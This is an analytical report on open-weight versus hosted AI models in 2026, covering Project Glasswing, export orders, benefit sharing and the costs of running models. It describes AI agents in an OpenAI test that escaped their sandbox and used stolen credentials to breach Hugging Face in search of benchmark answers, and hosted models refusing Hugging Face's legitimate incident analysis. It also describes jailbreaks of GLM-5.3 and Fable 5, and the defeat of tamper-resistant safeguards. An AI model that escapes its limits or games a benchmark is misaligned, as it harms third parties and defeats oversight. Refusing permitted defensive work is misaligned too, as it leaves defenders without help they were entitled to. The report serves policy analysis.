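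Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Anthropic said no company yet had safeguards strong enough to release such a model to the public.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteer maintainers. By late May it had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched only 75. Anthropic said that the usual 90-day period before disclosure had barely begun and that it had probably missed some patches. It also acknowledged that its reports were adding to an overloaded system. Some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

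The gap remained in November. Poireault reported that Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck had counted 217 flaws marked fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers in Anthropic's public ledger as of 2 November. Garrity wrote in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that the ledger had gained only 15 fixes since early September. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities.

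Part of the criticism depends on which count is used. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared Garrity's count with Anthropic's dashboard and found 629 flaws for which maintainers had issued a patch, including the 217 marked fixed. Neither figure includes the flaws that Microsoft, Cisco and other partners repaired in their own products, which may be the larger benefit. Anthropic reported that 94.2% of findings were genuine, but Cornelißen noted that this rate covers only the 17% of findings that outside firms had checked and counts duplicates as valid.

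Garrity also observed that attackers had exploited only two of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. The flaws may have been unimportant, or defenders may have reached them first. Even on Anthropic's higher figure, maintainers had patched about one in eight of the 5,087 flaws reported to them. Access to the model gave volunteers more flaws to fix without giving them more time to do the work.

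### What a four-month lead buys

How much a delay is worth depends on how soon somebody else releases a similar model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months, measured by the length of the software tasks they can complete. It also cites an average of about four months from the research group Epoch AI. On hacking skills, the UK's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

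The interval was similar for Mythos. In August 2026, less than five months after Glasswing began, the Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3, a model with strong hacking skills. Maintainers take two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw, according to Anthropic, and by convention users get about 45 more days to install the patch before anyone publishes details. A flaw reported in April could therefore be fixed on most computers by late June, but one reported in late July would still be open on many of them when GLM-5.3 was released. VulnCheck counted 202 of the 2,736 published findings marked as fixed in the ledger on 8 September.

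A published security fix can help attackers by showing them where the flaw was. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 the fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to Firefox users. The model built web pages that could read a file from a visitor's computer, and this worked against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, after more than $100,000 of preparation and earlier tests. The fastest took 12 hours. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed. Defenders can keep fixes private until they are ready to send them out, but a head start in finding flaws helps them less if they install fixes slowly.

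One developer also cannot extend the lead alone, because it ends when any company publishes the weights of a comparable model. Suppose three companies could release equally dangerous models in January, May and June. If the first company waits a year but the second publishes its weights on schedule, attackers get such a model in May instead of January. The first company's remaining eight months of restraint withhold its own model, but attackers already have the ability. By then its model may also pass the marginal-risk test. Restraint still matters most for the company that is ahead, since only it can provide the first few months of warning.

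### GLM-5.3 and the replies to Anthropic

On 14 August, Z.ai announced that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for about two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected partners got the model first. Baptista and Chen quoted an analyst who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly giving safety as its reason for delaying open weights. Z.ai also planned to reserve the most sensitive functions for verified users, which is hard to enforce once people can download and alter the model.

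Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, according to Anthropic's assessment, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. GLM-5.3 also wrote working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Anthropic concluded that the release had significantly increased what malicious actors could do, but acknowledged that defenders could use the model too.

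Anthropic sells closed models, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion. However, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also assessed GLM-5.3 and rated it the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports more reassuring results from July, when American and British government evaluators found that another Chinese open model, Kimi K3, failed in all 41 tasks to run code of its choice on a target. The best closed models, with safeguards off, averaged 20 successes. Those results predate GLM-5.3 and, given the Firefox attacks in the autumn, are a poor guide to what open models can do now.

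The better reply is that a company choosing the defenders can leave some out. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reports that in July Hugging Face fought off an intruder with GLM-5.2, the previous model in the series, after a commercial model had refused to help. A defender with open weights doesn't need approval in the middle of an attack. In the wider debate that followed Anthropic's report, summarised in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wanted America to build more open models. Elizabeth Seger, now at the Tony Blair Institute, said the clearest argument for open models was to prevent a mass concentration of power. Glasswing could avoid delays in an emergency by approving more defenders in advance, but Anthropic would still decide whom to approve.

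### American policy since 2024

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency that advises the US president, examined open weights in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (July 2024). It concluded that the evidence at the time neither justified restricting them nor ruled out restricting them later. It recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it against agreed thresholds, and be ready to act, if necessary by restricting access, rather than impose limits immediately or simply promote openness.

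NTIA did not recommend requiring staged release or hosted access in place of open weights, partly because evidence of added risk was thin and partly because open weights had benefits, such as wider participation in research, more competition and private use of a model. Private use is one benefit that is hard to replace with hosted access, since a hosted model can offer it only if the provider runs the model where the customer keeps the data.

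In January 2025 the Biden administration put export controls on the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted published weights. The Trump administration dropped that rule in May, and its AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open-weight models but let developers decide whether to release weights. In June 2026 the government intervened in hosted access by restricting Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to US citizens, and Anthropic suspended Fable 5, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. Partners who depend on a company's servers can therefore lose access because of a government's decision as well as the company's.

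In July 2026 officials reportedly considered banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Many technology companies signed a letter in support of open weights. Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive wrote in *Our position on open-weights models* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had never sought a ban and that open models without dangerous abilities were a public good. *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) accused the company of opposing what makes open models useful. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban and decided against it. The ban would have done little to prevent misuse, since criminals could have kept downloading the same files.

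### Opening a model when defences are ready

A developer could keep a dangerous model closed for a limited time and publish the weights once society can cope with them. In *Nonproliferation is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), Helen Toner of Georgetown University called the time before an ability spreads an "adaptation buffer" and argued that governments should use it to prepare. For hacking, that might mean patching the most important software and getting updates to users within days. For biology, it might mean having companies that sell synthetic DNA check their orders. A fixed delay can end before this work is finished, so the plan needs release conditions stated in advance and someone other than the developer to judge whether defenders have met them.

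The other possible condition is that the model carries safeguards its users cannot remove. Developers have tried to train for this by simulating attacks. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues searched for weights θ that kept two quantities low at once:

*L*(useful tasks, θ) + λ · average of *L*(safety, θ after attack)

Here *L* measures failure, λ sets how much safety counts, and the average is taken over many simulated rounds of hostile fine-tuning. The method's developers reported that it resisted thousands of steps of fine-tuning. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues then showed in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) that small changes to the attack could defeat the method. An attacker can choose a fine-tuning procedure that the training never simulated.

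The filtered models in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments did better, resisting up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of biological text. They could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt. Filtering suits knowledge that developers can separate from the rest. Hacking is harder to filter out because it draws on the programming skill that customers want. Z.ai had also deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws.

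Ordinary refusal training is much easier to remove, and users don't need to remove it themselves. In July 2026, according to Stokel-Walker, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labeled as having had their safeguards removed.

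## Hosted access and benefit sharing for other users

Most people who want an AI model don't plan to audit it or study its internals. A clinic may want help with its letters, and a startup may want to build a product. For these users, the usual substitute for downloading the weights is a hosted service. Whether that is good enough depends on what they wanted from open weights.

### Four meanings of democratising AI

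Advocates often say that publishing weights "democratises" AI. Seger and colleagues distinguished four meanings of the term: letting more people help develop models, letting more people use them, spreading the profits, and giving the public a say in decisions about AI.

| Aim | What published weights add | Proposed substitute | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Outsiders can examine and modify the model | Plugins, training and technical support | Plugins are common, under names such as apps and connectors |
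| Use | People can adapt the model to their own needs | A controlled model whose products everyone shares | Exists for some tasks |
| Profits | Users pay the developer nothing, and rivals can compete | Taxes or a windfall clause | Ordinary taxes; no leading developer appears to have signed a windfall clause |
| Governance | Little for the general public | Public deliberation and regulation | Consultations that rarely bind companies; some regulation |

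Plugins are the closest hosted equivalent to building on a downloaded model. A hotel, for example, can connect its booking system to ChatGPT, but it cannot retrain ChatGPT, and OpenAI can remove the connection.

Seger and colleagues gave the example of a drug-discovery model that could also design poisons. A few people could run it in a controlled setting while everyone who needed the medicines received them. Project Glasswing is similar, since people who have never used Mythos benefit from the repairs to Firefox.

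A windfall clause would apply only to profits equal to a substantial fraction of the world's output. At a threshold of 1%, or more than $1 trillion a year, no company would owe anything yet. OpenAI once had a related arrangement that capped investors' returns and assigned the excess to its non-profit parent. It dropped the cap when it restructured in October 2025, and the non-profit received a stake of about 26% instead.

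Companies have also tried public deliberation. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results. It later added one principle from the exercise, on disability, to the principles it used for Claude 3. Anthropic chose what to ask participants and decided how much of their input to adopt.

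### The case for owning a copy

Mark Zuckerberg made the best-known business case for open weights in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024), a letter published with Meta's Llama 3.1. He argued that organisations need to train models on their own data without sending it to a supplier, and that they do not want to depend on a company that can change its model, terms or prices. He also estimated that developers could run the largest Llama 3.1 model for about half the price of a closed model such as GPT-4o.

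In Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* (2023), signatories including Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that openness supports independent research, public scrutiny and new competitors. They accepted that people can abuse open models, but said the same was true of closed ones.

In an early 2024 survey by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, large companies adopting open models said control of their data and the ability to customise were more important reasons than cost. Cost may matter more now, as Constellation Research's *Anthropic* reports that businesses facing high bills for hosted models are considering open ones more seriously.

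In July 2026 more than 200 companies and other organisations signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that Microsoft published on its website. They argued that a business should be able to use a small, cheap model for routine work and pay for the most capable one only when necessary. They also wanted customers to keep the value they create by adapting a model. A company that fine-tunes a hosted model usually cannot take the result to another supplier. The signatories conceded that developers lose control over a model when they release its weights.

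Better terms of service could address some of these complaints. A provider can lower its prices, promise to keep a version available for several years, or delete customers' data immediately. It can also install a closed model in the customer's own data centre, as Google does with Gemini, which solves much of the privacy problem. However, the provider's other duties can limit what it offers. Anthropic required 30-day retention of customers' data for Fable 5 so that it could investigate attempts to defeat the safeguards, and acknowledged that this had a real cost for its business.

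### The signatories' interests and Anthropic's reply

The letter followed the release of Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Many signatories had money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out computing power. In September Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, another signatory, for $12.93 billion. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who says he co-authored the letter, promised that Hugging Face would stay open to every model builder and would not require Nvidia's chips. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) describes the purchase as part of an effort to control more of the software AI developers rely on. A month earlier Nvidia had made a $6 billion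 agreement with Poolside, an open-weight developer that had also signed the letter, according to Semafor's *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for nearly $13 billion*.

Meta's reasons were partly defensive. Zuckerberg wrote that Apple's rules had limited what Meta could build for phones, and that Meta did not want to depend on a competitor's AI in the same way. Meta did not sell access to models, so it lost little by giving one away. Seger and colleagues had pointed out that a company that gives a model away can also bring outsiders' improvements into its own products and hire people who already know its tools.

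Meta's position then changed. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it open sourced, and in April 2026 Meta launched a new leading model, Muse Spark, without publishing the weights. It said it hoped to open later versions, and it still signed the July letter. Businesses that had built on Llama kept their copies, but they had no right to the weights of its successor and could fall behind.

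Companies that sell closed models have interests too. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports the charge by White House adviser David Sacks and others that safety rules for open models could entrench the largest companies. OpenAI signed the letter two days after that article appeared, but Anthropic did not sign it.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the signatories were right about access and customer control, and about competition in at least some uses. He disputed their claims about safety, arguing that broad access might help attackers more than defenders. He was especially concerned about biology, where a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while vaccines and other defences would take years. He therefore wanted mandatory testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to determine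 whether openness adds risk. This would not affect most open models. If a model failed, people who wanted to use it would again depend on a hosted service, and Amodei did not say what terms they should get.

### The Hugging Face breach

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 came from a test at OpenAI. OpenAI (2026) reports that it was measuring the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype on the ExploitGym benchmark, with their refusals reduced and the usual filters switched off. The models escaped the test environment through an unknown flaw in software that fetched code packages. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the benchmark's answers, and used stolen credentials and further flaws to reach its production database.

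Hugging Face tried to use leading models behind commercial APIs to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the requests contained real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an intruder. The team instead ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours work that would usually take days.

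Better terms of access would probably have prevented the refusals. OpenAI already had a programme for vetted defenders, Trusted Access for Cyber, but added Hugging Face only after the breach. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem on the incident, wrote for the training organisation SANS that an exception process is no substitute for an open-weight model that a security team has already tested. An approval can cover the wrong person or the wrong kind of request, and a team may learn this only during an attack.

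The log referred to live credentials, which stayed on Hugging Face's machines because the model ran there. Even with approval, using OpenAI's API would have meant sending this evidence to the company whose models had broken in, though Hugging Face did not yet know they were responsible.

The incident is a good argument for having an open model ready, but a weaker one for removing safeguards from hosted services. Hugging Face said it was not arguing against such safeguards. Hugging Face also had unusual resources. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion weights, according to Forkast, and a reader commenting on the disclosure asked whether a smaller organisation could do anything useful with a model that has 27 billion.

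### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected Glasswing partners. On 12 June the US government ordered it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company had to disable both models for every customer. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Its other models remained available.

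The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after an absence of about 19 days. Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 slightly earlier, after the government approved it on 26 June.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. Anthropic found that weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, so the order achieved little by the marginal-risk test. Customers also got back a slightly different product, because Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the reported technique but also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

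No contract with Anthropic could have overridden the order. A working nationality check would have let American customers keep their access, and an advance promise of a replacement model would have reduced the disruption for everyone. Anthropic asked for a transparent process set out in law, which might have prevented the order or given customers time to prepare. Even with all these measures, a hospital in Lyon would have no right to the service if the American government lawfully withheld it. Switching to another American supplier might not have helped, since the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to the German broadcaster DW. Even a government that forbids future releases of weights cannot disable copies already running abroad.

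### Sharing benefits between countries

The order was aimed at foreign users, so the episode bears directly on proposals to share AI's benefits internationally. GovAI's *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025) describes three reasons to share: to support economic growth in poorer countries, to help them decide their own technological future, and to serve foreign-policy aims such as winning partners for international rules on AI. It sorts the options by whether a country receives access to AI systems, the resources to build and run them, or money.

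Sharing access is the quickest option. A company can open an API to a new country without building anything there, and can offer poorer users a discount. This does more for growth than for self-determination, because the supplier still decides what the model does and whether the service continues. Published weights give the recipient more control. AI Singapore, a national programme, has adapted open models from Google and Alibaba to Southeast Asian languages for its SEA-LION series. It did not have to train those models from scratch, and it can keep using its versions if either company changes its plans.

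Access to computing power helps people who have the skills but lack the machines. A 2024 analysis published by the UN Development Programme estimated that only 5% of Africa's AI specialists had the computing power they needed. India has addressed a similar shortage through its IndiaAI Mission, which by late 2025 offered startups and researchers about 38,000 AI chips at a subsidised price of roughly 65 rupees (under a dollar) an hour. Chips are expensive, need reliable electricity and become outdated, and suppliers worry about who will use them. If the machines stay in the donor's country, the donor can cut off access.

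Money is the most flexible benefit to share, because recipients can spend it on teachers, data in local languages or health care unrelated to AI. In Kigali in April 2025, African governments proposed a $60 billion Africa AI Fund for infrastructure, companies and skills. At a summit in Delhi in February 2026, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a $3 billion fund to build basic AI capacity in developing countries. Both figures were targets rather than money already raised. Voluntary funds depend on donors, while a windfall clause would pay out only if one company became extraordinarily rich.

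Some writers from the Global South doubt that access is much of a benefit by itself. In *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020), the Ethiopian-born researcher Abeba Birhane argued that imported AI often fits African problems poorly, holds back local products and leaves the continent dependent on Western software. Discounted API access would address none of these objections. Open weights partly address the objection about local products, since local firms can build on them, but a developer abroad still chose the training data and may never release another version.

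### Free accounts for academic researchers

OpenAI's offer to scientists is the kind of generous access that Birhane's argument calls into question. In July 2026, OpenAI announced in *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* that 100,000 researchers would get its leading models free. By 10 August it had more than 13,000 applications, representing up to 65,000 seats, and chose the first 10,000 by lottery. In November, in *Broadening access to AI for scientists*, OpenAI raised the total to as many as 200,000 researchers and offered 50,000 new grants, first come, first served.

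A chemist with one of these accounts can use ChatGPT to search the literature, write code and analyse results. A laboratory with little money might not be able to do this work without one. The account would be much less useful to a researcher who studies AI itself, because it does not let anyone record the model's internal activity, see its training data or keep a version after OpenAI retires it.

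OpenAI also sets the terms and can change them. The July grants allowed up to four collaborators and included GPT-5.6 Sol Pro. Grants approved after 16 November provide three seats on the cheaper Plus plan for up to 12 months. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* lists only natural sciences, mathematics, computing and engineering as eligible fields, and limits applications to faculty and postdoctoral researchers at eligible institutions in supported countries. OpenAI may study how participants use their accounts, but does not train models on their data by default.

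### What it takes to run an open model

A free download can also be out of reach. Kimi K3 reportedly has 2.8 trillion weights. Developers often compress each weight to 4 bits, or half a byte, to save memory:

2.8 trillion × 4 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes

An AI chip with 80 gigabytes of memory can hold about one-eighteenth of that. Large models of this kind use only some of their weights for each word, which saves computation, but all the weights must still be in memory.

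| Model | Weights | Memory at 4 bits | 80-gigabyte chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion (reported) | 1,400 GB | 18 |
| GLM-5.2 | 744 billion | 372 GB | 5 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 27 billion | 13.5 GB | 1, or a good laptop |

These are minimums, because the chips also need memory for the text they are processing. Servers usually hold eight chips, so an organisation would probably rent three servers for Kimi K3. At $2.50 per chip per hour, 24 chips running continuously would cost about $525,000 a year, not including maintenance staff.

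Most users of such a model will therefore rent it too. They still benefit from the published weights, because several hosting companies can offer the same model and compete on price, and customers can switch between them. But their data goes to the company they choose, so they lose the privacy that Zuckerberg and the letter's signatories promised.

In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman and colleagues compared two open-weight and two closed models and found that resourcing, usability and utility affected access to all four. A closed model with a simple phone app may reach more people than an open one that needs a team of engineers to run it.

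Smaller open models avoid much of this expense. In November 2026, Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, described running Qwen 3.8 27B on a laptop. InkubaLM, a 2024 model from the South African company Lelapa AI, is much smaller. It has 0.4 billion weights and covers five African languages, including Swahili and Hausa. Such models store less knowledge than the leading ones and handle long, difficult tasks worse. The law firm Mishcon de Reya lists analyzing sensitive data as a legitimate professional use of open models, and a small model may be able to do some of that work, such as sorting a clinic's letters. The clinic could then continue this work when its internet connection fails.
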